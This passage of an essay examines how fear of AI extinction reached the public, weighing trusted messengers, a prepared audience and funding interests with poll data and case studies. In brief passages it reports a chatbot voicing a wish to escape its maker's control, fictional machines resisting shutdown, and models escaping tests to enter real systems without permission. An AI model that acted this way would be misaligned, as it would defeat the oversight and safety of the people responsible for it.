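Regular listeners also heard Adams, whom they knew for talking about money, say that nothing else mattered. He compared the conversation to hearing a doctor deliver a terminal diagnosis. The hosts normally reserved their discussion after each show for paying subscribers, but they released this one, Bankless' *DEBRIEF* (2023), to everyone the next day, with a note that the fate of humanity might depend on it. Listeners who relied on Adams to interpret technology may have been swayed as much by his alarm as by anything Yudkowsky said.

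Some listeners argued back, and the hosts put their questions to Yudkowsky at a follow-up session. One thought that an AI without a body would still need human hands. Others suggested that a system trained on human writing would absorb human values, and Adams reported that a group of listeners had dismissed the whole thing as "Doomerism". This exchange was closer to the conversations in the Decatur study than podcasts usually are. It also shows that the episode did not persuade every listener, and nobody measured how many it did persuade.

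Yudkowsky expected the interview to do more harm than good. When asked what had changed since his earlier appearances, he said it was partly that he had run out of hopeful approaches, and partly that AI had become powerful enough for him to say what he had long thought without completely baffling people. By his account, progress in AI had prepared the audience before the interview.

### Hinton and Bengio

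Scientists have a different kind of authority from podcast hosts. People follow a host for years and come to trust his judgement, even on subjects that neither they nor the host know well. Few people had heard of Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio before 2023, and those who believed them did so because reporters explained that they had helped to invent the technology. Both men had also changed their minds about the risk, unlike the specialists who had been warning of it for years.

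Hinton's first warning drew much less attention than his second. In March 2023, while still at Google, he told CBS that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. On 1 May the New York Times reported that he had left the company so that he could speak freely. His warning was much the same, but his resignation was news, and it suggested that he had given something up. He gave up less than it seemed, since he was 75, worked part-time and, according to MIT Sloan, left partly because of his age.

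Hinton's warning had brought him more than a thousand interview requests by late 2023, when Toronto Life profiled him in *Rage Against the Machine*, and he had appeared on CNN, the BBC and 60 Minutes. Snoop Dogg told a conference in Beverly Hills that he had heard "the old dude that created AI" say it was not safe. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who advises Google DeepMind, called the warning a "thunderclap" and said it had such force because people rarely change sides, let alone the most influential person in the field. Elon Musk had been giving similar warnings for years, but few AI experts had taken them seriously.

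Where Hinton got the idea is less clear. He told Toronto Life that his change of mind came from his own research. He had been trying to design AI that used as little energy as a brain, and found that the more brain-like versions learned less well. Large digital systems could copy what they learned across thousands of machines, while his brain-like ones passed on knowledge slowly, like a human teacher. In *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), he said that he had more or less ignored the existential threat until PaLM, a Google system, could explain why a joke was funny. Fortune (2023) quoted him telling another interviewer that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

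These accounts do not attribute his fear of intelligent machines to any newsletter or podcast. Yet the reason he gave for it was the specialists' argument of instrumental convergence. He said that gaining more control is a natural subgoal of any goal. Most likely, he had known the argument for years and did not take it seriously until his estimate of the technology changed.

Bengio left a much better record of his conversion in his August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He explains that he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about controlling advanced AI. The book gave the full argument, and few messengers would have been more credible to a computer scientist than Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Bengio understood the argument but carried on as before, because human-level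 AI seemed decades or centuries away and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to be frightening.

When ChatGPT came out, he began by looking for its mistakes. (Time describes his first reaction as "visceral", which makes the change sound quicker than his own account does.) Over the next month or two, its command of language increasingly impressed him, and GPT-4 then showed progress in reasoning, where he had thought AI was weakest. His estimate of the time until human-level AI fell to between five and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He signed the pause letter, and says he read more about AI safety only after he had become alarmed.

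Bengio's account is some evidence against the view that trusted messengers spread the argument. A trusted messenger with the complete argument had little effect on him in 2019, but two products had a large one in 2023. Russell's book may still have mattered, because by then Bengio knew what to be alarmed about. He may also be wrong about his own reasons, as the women in Decatur often were.

David Krueger, who had studied under Bengio in Montreal, may also have influenced him. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had worried about extinction since 2012 and had raised it at every opportunity for more than a decade, while most researchers treated the subject as taboo and feared that discussing it would hurt their careers. Bengio thanks him in the acknowledgements of his essay. A former student repeatedly raising the same subject closely resembles the personal influence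 that Katz and Lazarsfeld described, but the acknowledgement doesn't show how much difference Krueger made.

Neither scientist could control how reporters used his words. Hinton had to explain that he had not left Google to criticise it. The BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told anyone that.

### Twenty-two words

Krueger also proposed a public statement about extinction. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released it on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

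Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, explained why the statement was so short in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The signatories agreed that powerful AI was dangerous but disagreed about what might go wrong and what to do about it. A list of 30 proposed measures would have diluted the message, and every item would have given somebody a reason not to sign. The pause letter, which made a specific demand, had drawn few signatures from the leading AI companies.

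In Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, Hendrycks gave a separate reason for using the word "extinction". He said "existential risk" would have worked like a Rorschach test, because people take it to mean different things, and the organisers did not want anyone to think they meant a damaged economy. He admitted that many of them also worried about other risks. Choosing "extinction" made the sentence clearer but gave a narrower picture of what its supporters feared.

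DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the statement did not specify the risks, their severity, or who should do what about them. A professor of AI made a similar complaint in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”*. He had met many of the signatories and thought them solid scientists, but he believed that such wording was bound to cause alarm and that they should have explained how extinction could come about. A man with no academic standing had given nearly the whole argument on Bankless, whereas the statement contained no argument, so anyone it persuaded must have been relying on the signatories' names.

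According to Roose, the organisers first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached several AI companies, where some employees signed. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had been worried in private. If he and Krueger are right about the earlier silence, the statement mostly changed what experts were willing to say in public, much as Granovetter's threshold model would predict. That could still have a large effect on everyone else, who can only go by what experts say.

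One signatory, who gives talks to charities, business leaders and officials, has said that almost every talk includes a slide showing the statement and some of its signatories. The statement also reached local television. CBS News asked passers-by about AI, read out the statement and introduced Krueger as one of its hundreds of signatories. Viewers who had already seen the statement in a newspaper might have taken him for another expert who agreed with it, although he had started it.

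The statement's critics explained its spread differently. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told Heaven that there was no more evidence for the danger than in 1950 and that "ghost stories are contagious". Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, called the warnings "preposterously ridiculous". Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) reported a suspicion that industry leaders were exaggerating the threat to look both powerful and responsible. That suspicion fits Altman better than Hinton, who had just left the industry.

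### Did the messengers lead or follow?

Podcast audiences are small compared with a country's population, and they choose what they listen to, so no cryptocurrency show could have moved national opinion by itself. The usual reply is that its listeners could pass the argument on, as the two-step flow predicts. That is possible, but there is very little evidence that the reporters who covered AI in May had been listening to Bankless in February.

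The best-documented route into national politics bypassed the podcasts. At a White House briefing at the end of March, a reporter asked about the prospect that "literally everyone on Earth will die", a phrase from an article Yudkowsky had just published in Time. *Facing ai extinction* (Krueger, 2023) describes how the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not suppress her laughter. In July, White House staff were talking to Hinton, a scientist who had come to share Yudkowsky's fear, and told him about the AI companies' voluntary safety commitments before Congress knew of them. This contrast is about the strongest evidence there is that the messenger mattered, but it is only one comparison, between a press briefing and a private conversation nearly four months apart. In between, the pause letter became famous, the extinction statement was published and the Senate held a hearing.

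A harder objection is that the hosts and scientists were following the public. Adams began with ChatGPT because his listeners were already using it. Yudkowsky told Patel that he had expected no popular support for halting AI, but friends then told him that people outside the technology industry were quite open to the idea. Even the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented the statement as confirming "growing public sentiment" and cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. This evidence suggests that the public was uneasy before the most eminent scientists signed the statement.

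Defenders of this view can answer that curiosity about a chatbot is very different from believing that AI could cause extinction, and that somebody had to connect the two. Adams, for example, could have spent his 98 minutes telling listeners how to make money with ChatGPT. The 61% figure is weaker evidence against the view than it looks, since people may agree that AI "threatens humanity's future" while thinking of unemployment or fake news.

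The decline in public discussion after 2023 is harder to reconcile with this view. Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky all kept giving warnings, but the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) observed that most people stopped talking about the end of the world and used AI for tasks such as planning their children's birthday parties. If trusted messengers were enough to sustain public interest, it should not have faded while they were still giving warnings.

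Resignations from AI companies offer a rough comparison, because the messengers and their messages were similar. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, got about 1 million in two days. Jacob Coxon passed 100 million within days in September 2026. None of the three was famous outside the field, and Fortune's reporter found nothing obviously new in Coxon's argument, only greater reach and a more receptive political climate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) added that Americans had been souring on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject.

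Hinton and the others may have spent three years preparing the audience that Coxon found, but that is a poor defence of this view because it could be offered whatever had happened.

### When a link is necessary

A link was necessary if the people after it would not have taken up the argument without it. Coming first does not prove that a link was necessary, as Piper's appearance on Klein's show illustrates. Borrowed wording is better evidence. The phrase quoted at the White House could only have come from Yudkowsky, directly or through someone repeating him. Testimony also helps, particularly when it goes against what the witness might like to believe. The most informative example is Bengio's admission that Russell's book left him unmoved.

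To test whether the Bankless episode of 20 February 2023 changed its audience's minds, researchers would need to have asked listeners about AI before and after it, and put the same questions to followers of another cryptocurrency show that ignored the subject. A larger shift among Bankless listeners would be evidence that it did. Experiments that attach the same warning to different speakers can isolate the effect of trust more cleanly, although participants have to pay attention, while podcast listeners are often doing something else as they listen.

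Even a perfect test of one intermediary's influence could mislead, because the argument reached the public by many routes. Without Bankless, Yudkowsky would still have gone on Fridman's show, and without Hinton, reporters would have had Bengio. The intermediaries could have mattered as a group even if no single one was necessary. Testing this would require a place that ChatGPT reached but they did not, such as a country where people used ChatGPT heavily in early 2023 but local media carried little about Hinton or the extinction statement. If fear of extinction rose as quickly there as elsewhere, the intermediaries were probably not the cause.

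## The view that events and a prepared audience did the work

Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned about AI in 2014, and Yudkowsky made his case on Sam Harris's podcast in 2018. These warnings caused far less alarm than there was in 2023. The argument had hardly changed, but by 2023 anyone with an internet connection could talk to ChatGPT, and most people had known stories about dangerous machines since childhood. On this view, the podcast hosts and famous scientists told people something they already half believed, at a time when ChatGPT made it easier to believe.

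### What people could see for themselves

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free on 30 November 2022. Two months later, Monmouth University (2023) found that 60% of American adults had heard of products like it. People who tried it could see without an expert's help that a machine could now write a competent essay in seconds.

In February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, published a two-hour conversation with the chatbot that Microsoft had added to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot's replies included a wish to be free of Microsoft's control, a list of destructive acts such as hacking into computers, a declaration of love, and repeated suggestions that Roose was unhappily married. Within days, Microsoft limited the length of conversations with the chatbot. The episode looked like a small example of Carlsmith's second step, in which a system behaves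 in ways its designers did not intend. Roose published the conversation four days before Yudkowsky appeared on Bankless.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March. The company reported that it scored in about the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, while the model behind the original ChatGPT had scored in about the bottom tenth. Anyone who had used ChatGPT over the winter could see the difference for themselves.

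There is some evidence that experience of this kind changed people's minds about what AI can do. Jason Jones and Steven Skiena surveyed American adults in 2021 and again in 2023, and Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) reported that confidence in AI's capabilities had grown. The survey cannot separate the effect of using ChatGPT from the effect of reading about it. It also supports only the first step of the argument, the one about capable systems.

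The Bing episode is weaker evidence than it seems that direct experience spread these ideas. Microsoft had a waiting list for the chatbot, so most people learned of its behaviour from Roose or from reporters who quoted him. In the same column that described the behaviour, Roose told readers what to make of it, writing that he now worried less about factual errors than about systems that learned to influence their users and might one day carry out dangerous acts of their own.

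### Killer robots before ChatGPT

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in 1920, ends with the robots having killed all but one human. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a ship's computer kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. In the *Terminator* films, a military network starts a nuclear war after its operators try to shut it down. The last two plots contain a version of instrumental convergence, because both machines fight to avoid being switched off.

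Most people have seen stories like these. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. It also cites a survey in which 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. Newspapers seem a less likely source of the fear, since one analysis the paper mentions found that the New York Times had consistently published more optimistic than pessimistic coverage of AI.

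In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal measured how familiar such stories were in Britain several years before ChatGPT. They surveyed 1,078 people online and asked those who had heard of AI about eight short statements, four hopes and four fears. One fear was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Some 44% had come across this idea in the media or in conversation, making it the third most familiar of the eight, after people becoming too reliant on machines (55%) and computers making daily life easier (53%).

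People then rated each statement from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). For the idea of computers becoming more powerful than people, 45% gave one of the three most concerned scores and 7% gave one of the three most excited. On a similar scale for likelihood, 30% thought it likely and 16% unlikely. About a fifth expected it to affect them in their lifetime. Before mentioning any danger, the researchers had also asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. In response, 7.7% expressed unease, and 36 of the answers were as short as "scary" or "creepy".

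These results show that the audience already knew the general idea, but not that it expected extinction, because a computer can be more powerful than people without killing anyone. The link to fiction is mostly an inference. Only 14 respondents mentioned a film or other fiction, which Cave and colleagues considered too few to support a conclusion, although nobody had asked respondents where their ideas came from. People with lower incomes and less education were less familiar with the idea than others (39% compared with 47%), which surprised the researchers because tabloids so often illustrate AI stories with the Terminator.

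Familiar stories can also make a warning harder to take seriously, because anyone who has seen *The Terminator* has a ready reason to dismiss it as science fiction. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars. The scholars thought that popular stories about AI swing between catastrophe and miracle cure, and that both distract people from what the technology can do.

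### The Monmouth polls

The best evidence for a prepared audience comes from two American telephone polls, conducted eight years apart, that included the same question. For Monmouth University's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), interviewers asked 1,005 adults how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". They asked another 805 adults between 26 and 30 January 2023.

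| | 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried about a threat to human existence | 16% | 25% |
| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% |
| Not too worried | 28% | 28% |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% |
| Had heard a lot about recent developments in AI | 12% | 35% |
| Thought AI would do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| Thought that thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |

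The total who were worried rose from 44% to 55%. So by the end of January 2023, a majority of Americans said they were worried about the claim that the podcasts, the pause letter and Hinton would make famous over the next few months. Those later messengers can't have caused that level of worry. Opinion in Britain was fairly similar. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reported a British Science Association survey in which 36% of the public believed that AI threatened humanity's long-term survival.

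It is harder to say that ChatGPT caused the increase. The polls have margins of error of 3.1 and 5.7 points, so the true rise could be anywhere from about 5 to 17 points, and it could have happened at any time in those eight years. Before asking about human existence, the 2023 interviewers also asked about ChatGPT, students cheating, and whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way medicines are regulated. Those questions, which were not in the 2015 poll, may have made people more anxious.

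Worry also had little to do with how much people had heard about AI. In 2015, 44% of people who had heard a lot about recent developments were worried, compared with 47% of those who had heard nothing, and Monmouth University again found little difference between the groups in 2023. If ChatGPT had frightened people, those who had followed the news about it should have been more worried than those who had not. Among adults under 35, the share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 12% to 45%, but worry rose only from 42% to 46%. Among people aged 55 and over, worry rose from 49% to 61%. The samples for each age group are small, but there is no sign in them that the people most aware of AI became the most afraid of it.

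The polls are therefore good evidence that the audience was prepared, but weak evidence that ChatGPT had changed people's beliefs by January 2023. They also count against the idea that news coverage had been persuading people up to that point, whoever was quoted in it. General pessimism about AI is older still. When another polling firm asked in 1987 whether AI would do more harm than good, 39% said it would, almost the same share as in 2015 and 2023.

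Expressing worry when an interviewer asks about a subject is also very different from raising it unprompted. In 2015, 44% of Americans said they were worried about a threat to human existence, but politicians felt no pressure to act.

### Three resignations

The resignations of Jan Leike, Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon offer a rough test of how much the audience matters. All three left leading AI companies and explained why on X. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the Fortune article behind the usual comparison, reports 6.1 million views for Leike's post, about 1 million for Sharma's and more than 100 million for Coxon's.

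Coxon had the least standing of the three. Leike had co-led the OpenAI team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems, and Sharma had led Anthropic's research team on safeguards. Coxon, who was 27, trained models and had been at Anthropic for only a few months. If the messenger's authority determined how far a warning travelled, the three warnings should have ranked in closer to the reverse order.

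Several details in the Fortune article, including some of its numbers, need correction. Fortune disclosed that its journalists had used generative AI as a research tool for the article. Its figure for Sharma dates from the afternoon of the day he resigned, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Research Lead Resigns With Public Warning*, which attributes the figure to Forbes. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* later gave more than 7 million. On that count, Sharma reached about as many people as Leike. The article also reports Coxon's view count as "over 100 million accounts", although X counts repeat views by the same person. And it links an estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe to Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023, when the usual source for that range is a BBC interview from December 2024.

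The gap is still very large after these corrections. Coxon's post had 115 million views within a day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and more than 150 million by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026). Three days later, the technology blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million, about 24 times Sharma's later figure.

The messages were less alike than the comparison suggests. Leike complained mainly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril, but "not just from AI", and said he might study poetry. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked him for expressing a deep concern about "something". Coxon wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. A clear and frightening claim might have spread further than a vague one in any year.

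But that sentence is in the third of Coxon's seven posts. The 169 million views are for the first, which accuses two companies of irresponsibly "gambling with our lives" and does not mention extinction. Some of the people who saw it will have read no further, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people read the argument about existential risk.

### Why the third one spread

Lichtenberg thinks the difference was public anger about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies need. They were not a political issue when Hinton left Google, and hardly one when Leike resigned. By his account, opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma left. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of that year. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll opposed building data centres rapidly,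 and 77% worried about higher electricity prices.

People who are angry about their electricity bills do not necessarily fear extinction, but they may be glad to share a post by an insider who calls the same companies irresponsible. The first of Coxon's posts would have suited them. A message test from the previous year fits this reading. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that, among 1,063 respondents, warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

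Recent incidents are another possible explanation. PBS reported that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that models had escaped from tests and entered real computer systems without permission. Coxon called one of these incidents, an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, a warning shot. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and said the incidents and AI's new results in mathematics had since dried the ground out. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, so he had no reason to exaggerate the public's readiness to hear about it.

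Unlike the first two explanations, the third gives more weight to the messenger than to the audience. When Coxon posted, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. paddo argues that colleagues had met earlier resignations with silence, and that Hubinger and others turned one man's claim into a disclosure. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, also found the replies more shocking than the resignation. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, whom Yudkowsky had named on Bankless as someone who disagreed with him, now warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term.

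If those endorsements made the post spread, trusted interpreters mattered a great deal in 2026. But people also comment on posts because they are already popular. An hourly record of views before and after Hubinger's reply would show whether the popularity or the endorsement came first, though the earliest total from Axios dates from the following day. Dario Amodei's endorsement cannot have been the main cause. The post already had nearly all its views by 13 September, when Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

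Endorsement by insiders had not been enough earlier in the summer either. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Lichtenberg lists it among the warnings that never had an effect like Coxon's. The letter had famous signatories and came soon after a breakout by OpenAI's models, but it did not say bluntly that everyone might die.

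Coxon also had help. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before he posted his thread, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. The same day, Joe Rogan released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also warns of catastrophe. Interconnects describes this as ordinary media planning and adds that nobody involved, including Coxon, expected the thread to spread so far.

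That surprise suggests that luck played a large part. In an experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, more than 14,000 people chose among 48 songs by unknown bands. Some of them were split into eight separate groups and could see what earlier visitors in their own group had downloaded. One song of middling quality came first in one group and 40th in another. When people can see what others have chosen, small early differences in popularity grow, so a post can become hugely popular without being much better or better timed than its rivals.

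There were only three resignations, and they differed in at least five ways, so nobody can say which difference mattered most. The data-centre explanation would gain support if Coxon's post had spread fastest in places with disputed projects, and the incidents explanation would gain support if public interest in AI risk had already jumped in July. The comparison also provides little direct evidence about 2023, when there was no backlash over data centres and no model had broken into a real company. It mainly shows that a warning from a little-known researcher can spread much further than one from more senior researchers.

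### Why events might still need interpreters

Using ChatGPT does not by itself suggest that humanity could end. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked Americans about more obvious consequences, and almost two-thirds thought it very likely that students would use such programs to cheat, while 78% thought news articles written by AI would be a bad thing. A YouGov poll from the same week, which AI Impacts lists, asked about AI-written text and jobs. Pollsters chose these topics, so the polls are only indirect evidence of what users had in mind, but they suggest that a chatbot made people think first of homework and employment.

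Somebody had to explain how a program that writes essays could be an early form of something lethal. Even Yudkowsky told Bankless that ChatGPT posed no danger. Films show lethal machines but usually give hatred or revenge as the motive, so a viewer who tries a chatbot and finds it polite could reasonably decide that the films were wrong. The specialists' argument doesn't depend on hatred, and a person is unlikely to work it out from a few conversations with ChatGPT.

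Bengio's account suggests that people may need both the argument and a visible machine, since he had read Russell's book years before ChatGPT alarmed him. Millions of other people used ChatGPT without having read the argument, and many of them saw it only as a convenient way to write emails. If alarm requires both, whichever one changed between two occasions will look decisive. Yudkowsky made much the same case in 2018 and 2023, so comparing those appearances makes the machine look decisive. The messenger looks decisive if we compare the White House laughing at Yudkowsky's phrase with its later conversations with Hinton, because ChatGPT was already available on both occasions.

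Defenders of the events view can point to the 55% who were already worried in January 2023, before the year's best-known warnings. But that worry did not put extinction on the front pages. The headlines came in the spring, with the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement, rather than in December, when people were first trying ChatGPT. The timing of those warnings also depended on the technology. The pause letter appeared about two weeks after GPT-4 and named it in its central demand, and Hinton and Bengio both said that new systems had changed their minds.

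## The view that money and company interests spread it

Donors fund the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, the organisations behind the best-known warnings of 2023, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement. These facts support two different claims, which critics often combine into a single accusation. The first is that wealthy philanthropists built the organisations that took the argument to the press and politicians. The second is that AI companies profit when people believe their products could end the world. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, because a donor may have nothing to sell and a company may benefit from a warning it did nothing to spread.

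### The donors

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who studies how the press covers technology, made the case against the donors in *2023*, a Techdirt review of what she called the year of AI panic. By her account, the first stories about ChatGPT and similar tools dealt with copyright and cheating students. The tone changed in February 2023, when Kevin Roose published his conversation with the Bing chatbot in the New York Times. A Microsoft executive described the article as one of the most-read in the newspaper's history. News outlets then competed to publish more alarming headlines and drew new material from the two open letters. In June, Time put "The End of Humanity" on its cover.

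Weiss-Blatt argues that grants made this possible. She estimates that organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations can do the most good, had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where Carlsmith wrote his report. Its main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Weiss-Blatt, Open Philanthropy supplied more than 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funds, and Elon Musk supplied nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's.

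The claim that Musk supplied 90% of the institute's money is misleading. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt reports that the institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. The donor was Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. If Musk had also supplied 90% of the total, he would have given at least $4.5 billion, so the percentage must describe a narrower set of accounts. The institute was much richer than her first article implied, and much less dependent on Musk.

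The donors spent little of their money on persuading the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that for a decade they spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously. The people they supported found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government, and some donors paid for fellows in congressional offices. Public alarm rose only in 2023, after nine years of grants, which suggests that something else determined the timing.

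The money may still have mattered by paying for people to organise public statements. The Future of Life Institute had the staff to produce an open letter within weeks of GPT-4's release. Hinton could have given his interviews without any donor's help, but other scientists might have had no pause letter or extinction statement to sign.

Some of Weiss-Blatt's own evidence fits the prepared-audience explanation better. Steve Rose of the Guardian said that his article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as the one on best-case scenarios. Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. Philanthropic funding doesn't directly explain why so many people read these articles. Benj Edwards, a technology reporter, told her that everyone had grown up with science fiction about AI taking over the world and had been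 "primed and conditioned" to expect it. Newspapers had a commercial reason to publish frightening stories, regardless of who funded the people they quoted.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a harsher version of the charge, aimed at both donors and companies. He blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI, and in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would suit it.

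Some people who had paid for warnings about AI also owned part of a company that builds it. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that Anthropic's early investors included Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. But the institute's pause letter would have been an odd way to raise the value of Tallinn's shares, since its demand applied to Anthropic too. Sacks also has interests of his own, and recently launched a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums.

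### How companies might gain

The idea that warnings about AI are advertising has become more popular as AI companies have grown. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real and the warnings sincere, but thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to (*AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock market listings at around a trillion dollars, and investors will pay that much only for an extraordinarily powerful technology. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise argues that stories about AI destroying the world win press coverage and impress investors.

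One of the better examples comes from *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) about who is making people anxious about AI. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it warned that advanced AI had crossed a dangerous threshold, and on the same page it gave the price at which 12 organisations, including Apple, could use its new model. It also offered up to $100 million of free use. The danger was computer hacking, so the example shows a company using a product's dangerous abilities to sell it, but not using the threat of extinction.

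Serazio's own research gives some reason to doubt this view. He studied more than seventy recent television commercials for AI and found that they promised efficiency and help for entrepreneurs. Other commercials he describes offer to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. Companies don't seem to warn of doom when they choose and pay for the message themselves. They may pitch AI differently to investors, but they can excite investors without talking about extinction too. KQED describes a cycle in which big promises attract investment and the investment creates more hype, using Sora 2, an app for making short videos, as its example.

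Other critics worry less about sales than about the problems that the warnings draw attention away from. In May 2023 Hinton said that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a researcher whom Google had forced out in 2020, were less "existentially serious" than his own. Meredith Whittaker objected that AI was already doing serious harm to people with little power. Whittaker, who helped organise protests at Google and later ran Signal, has argued for years that the urgent problem is a few companies' control over the technology. In Scientific American in August 2023, Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who also left Google, listed wrongful arrests, surveillance and fake pornography as dangers of AI products already on sale. They argued that corporate laboratories used pseudoscientific reports about existential risk to direct regulators towards imaginary problems.

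AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* tries to show this change in official documents. It contrasts American and European papers from 2016 and 2021, which it says listed only proven risks, with a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement. The contrast is too sharp, because the Obama White House's main report on AI, from October 2016, discussed machines that might escape human control and leave people extinct. The report concluded that the idea should have little effect on current policy. Officials had heard the argument by 2016 and set it aside, and by 2023 they were willing to repeat it. That does not show that companies persuaded them, or that they did less about arrests and surveillance as a result.

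The distraction charge also depends on attention being limited, so that concern about one danger reduces concern about another. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list this among the points the two sides dispute. They also found that people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction support many of the same regulations. The deepest disagreement is about how likely uncontrollable AI is. This affects whether each side thinks the other is acting in good faith, because someone who considers the danger imaginary will naturally look for a hidden motive in people who warn of it.

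The last supposed benefit is regulatory capture, in which companies obtain rules that protect them from competitors. The suspicion was reasonable in 2023. That May, Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems, and OpenAI could afford to comply with licensing more easily than a start-up could. A month later, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's planned AI law.

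But companies usually fight regulation with other arguments. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how large AI companies and governments undermine regulation, and found that the most common arguments were that rules stifle innovation, create red tape or harm the national interest. *In DC a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a news report, describes a loosely coordinated campaign to present AI as a business opportunity and play down the existential danger. IBM and Meta led the campaign, with help from the chipmaker Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. AI companies therefore did not share a single interest in spreading the existential risk argument, since a few might have gained from strict rules for powerful models while many others spent money to prevent them.

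### Scott Alexander's reply

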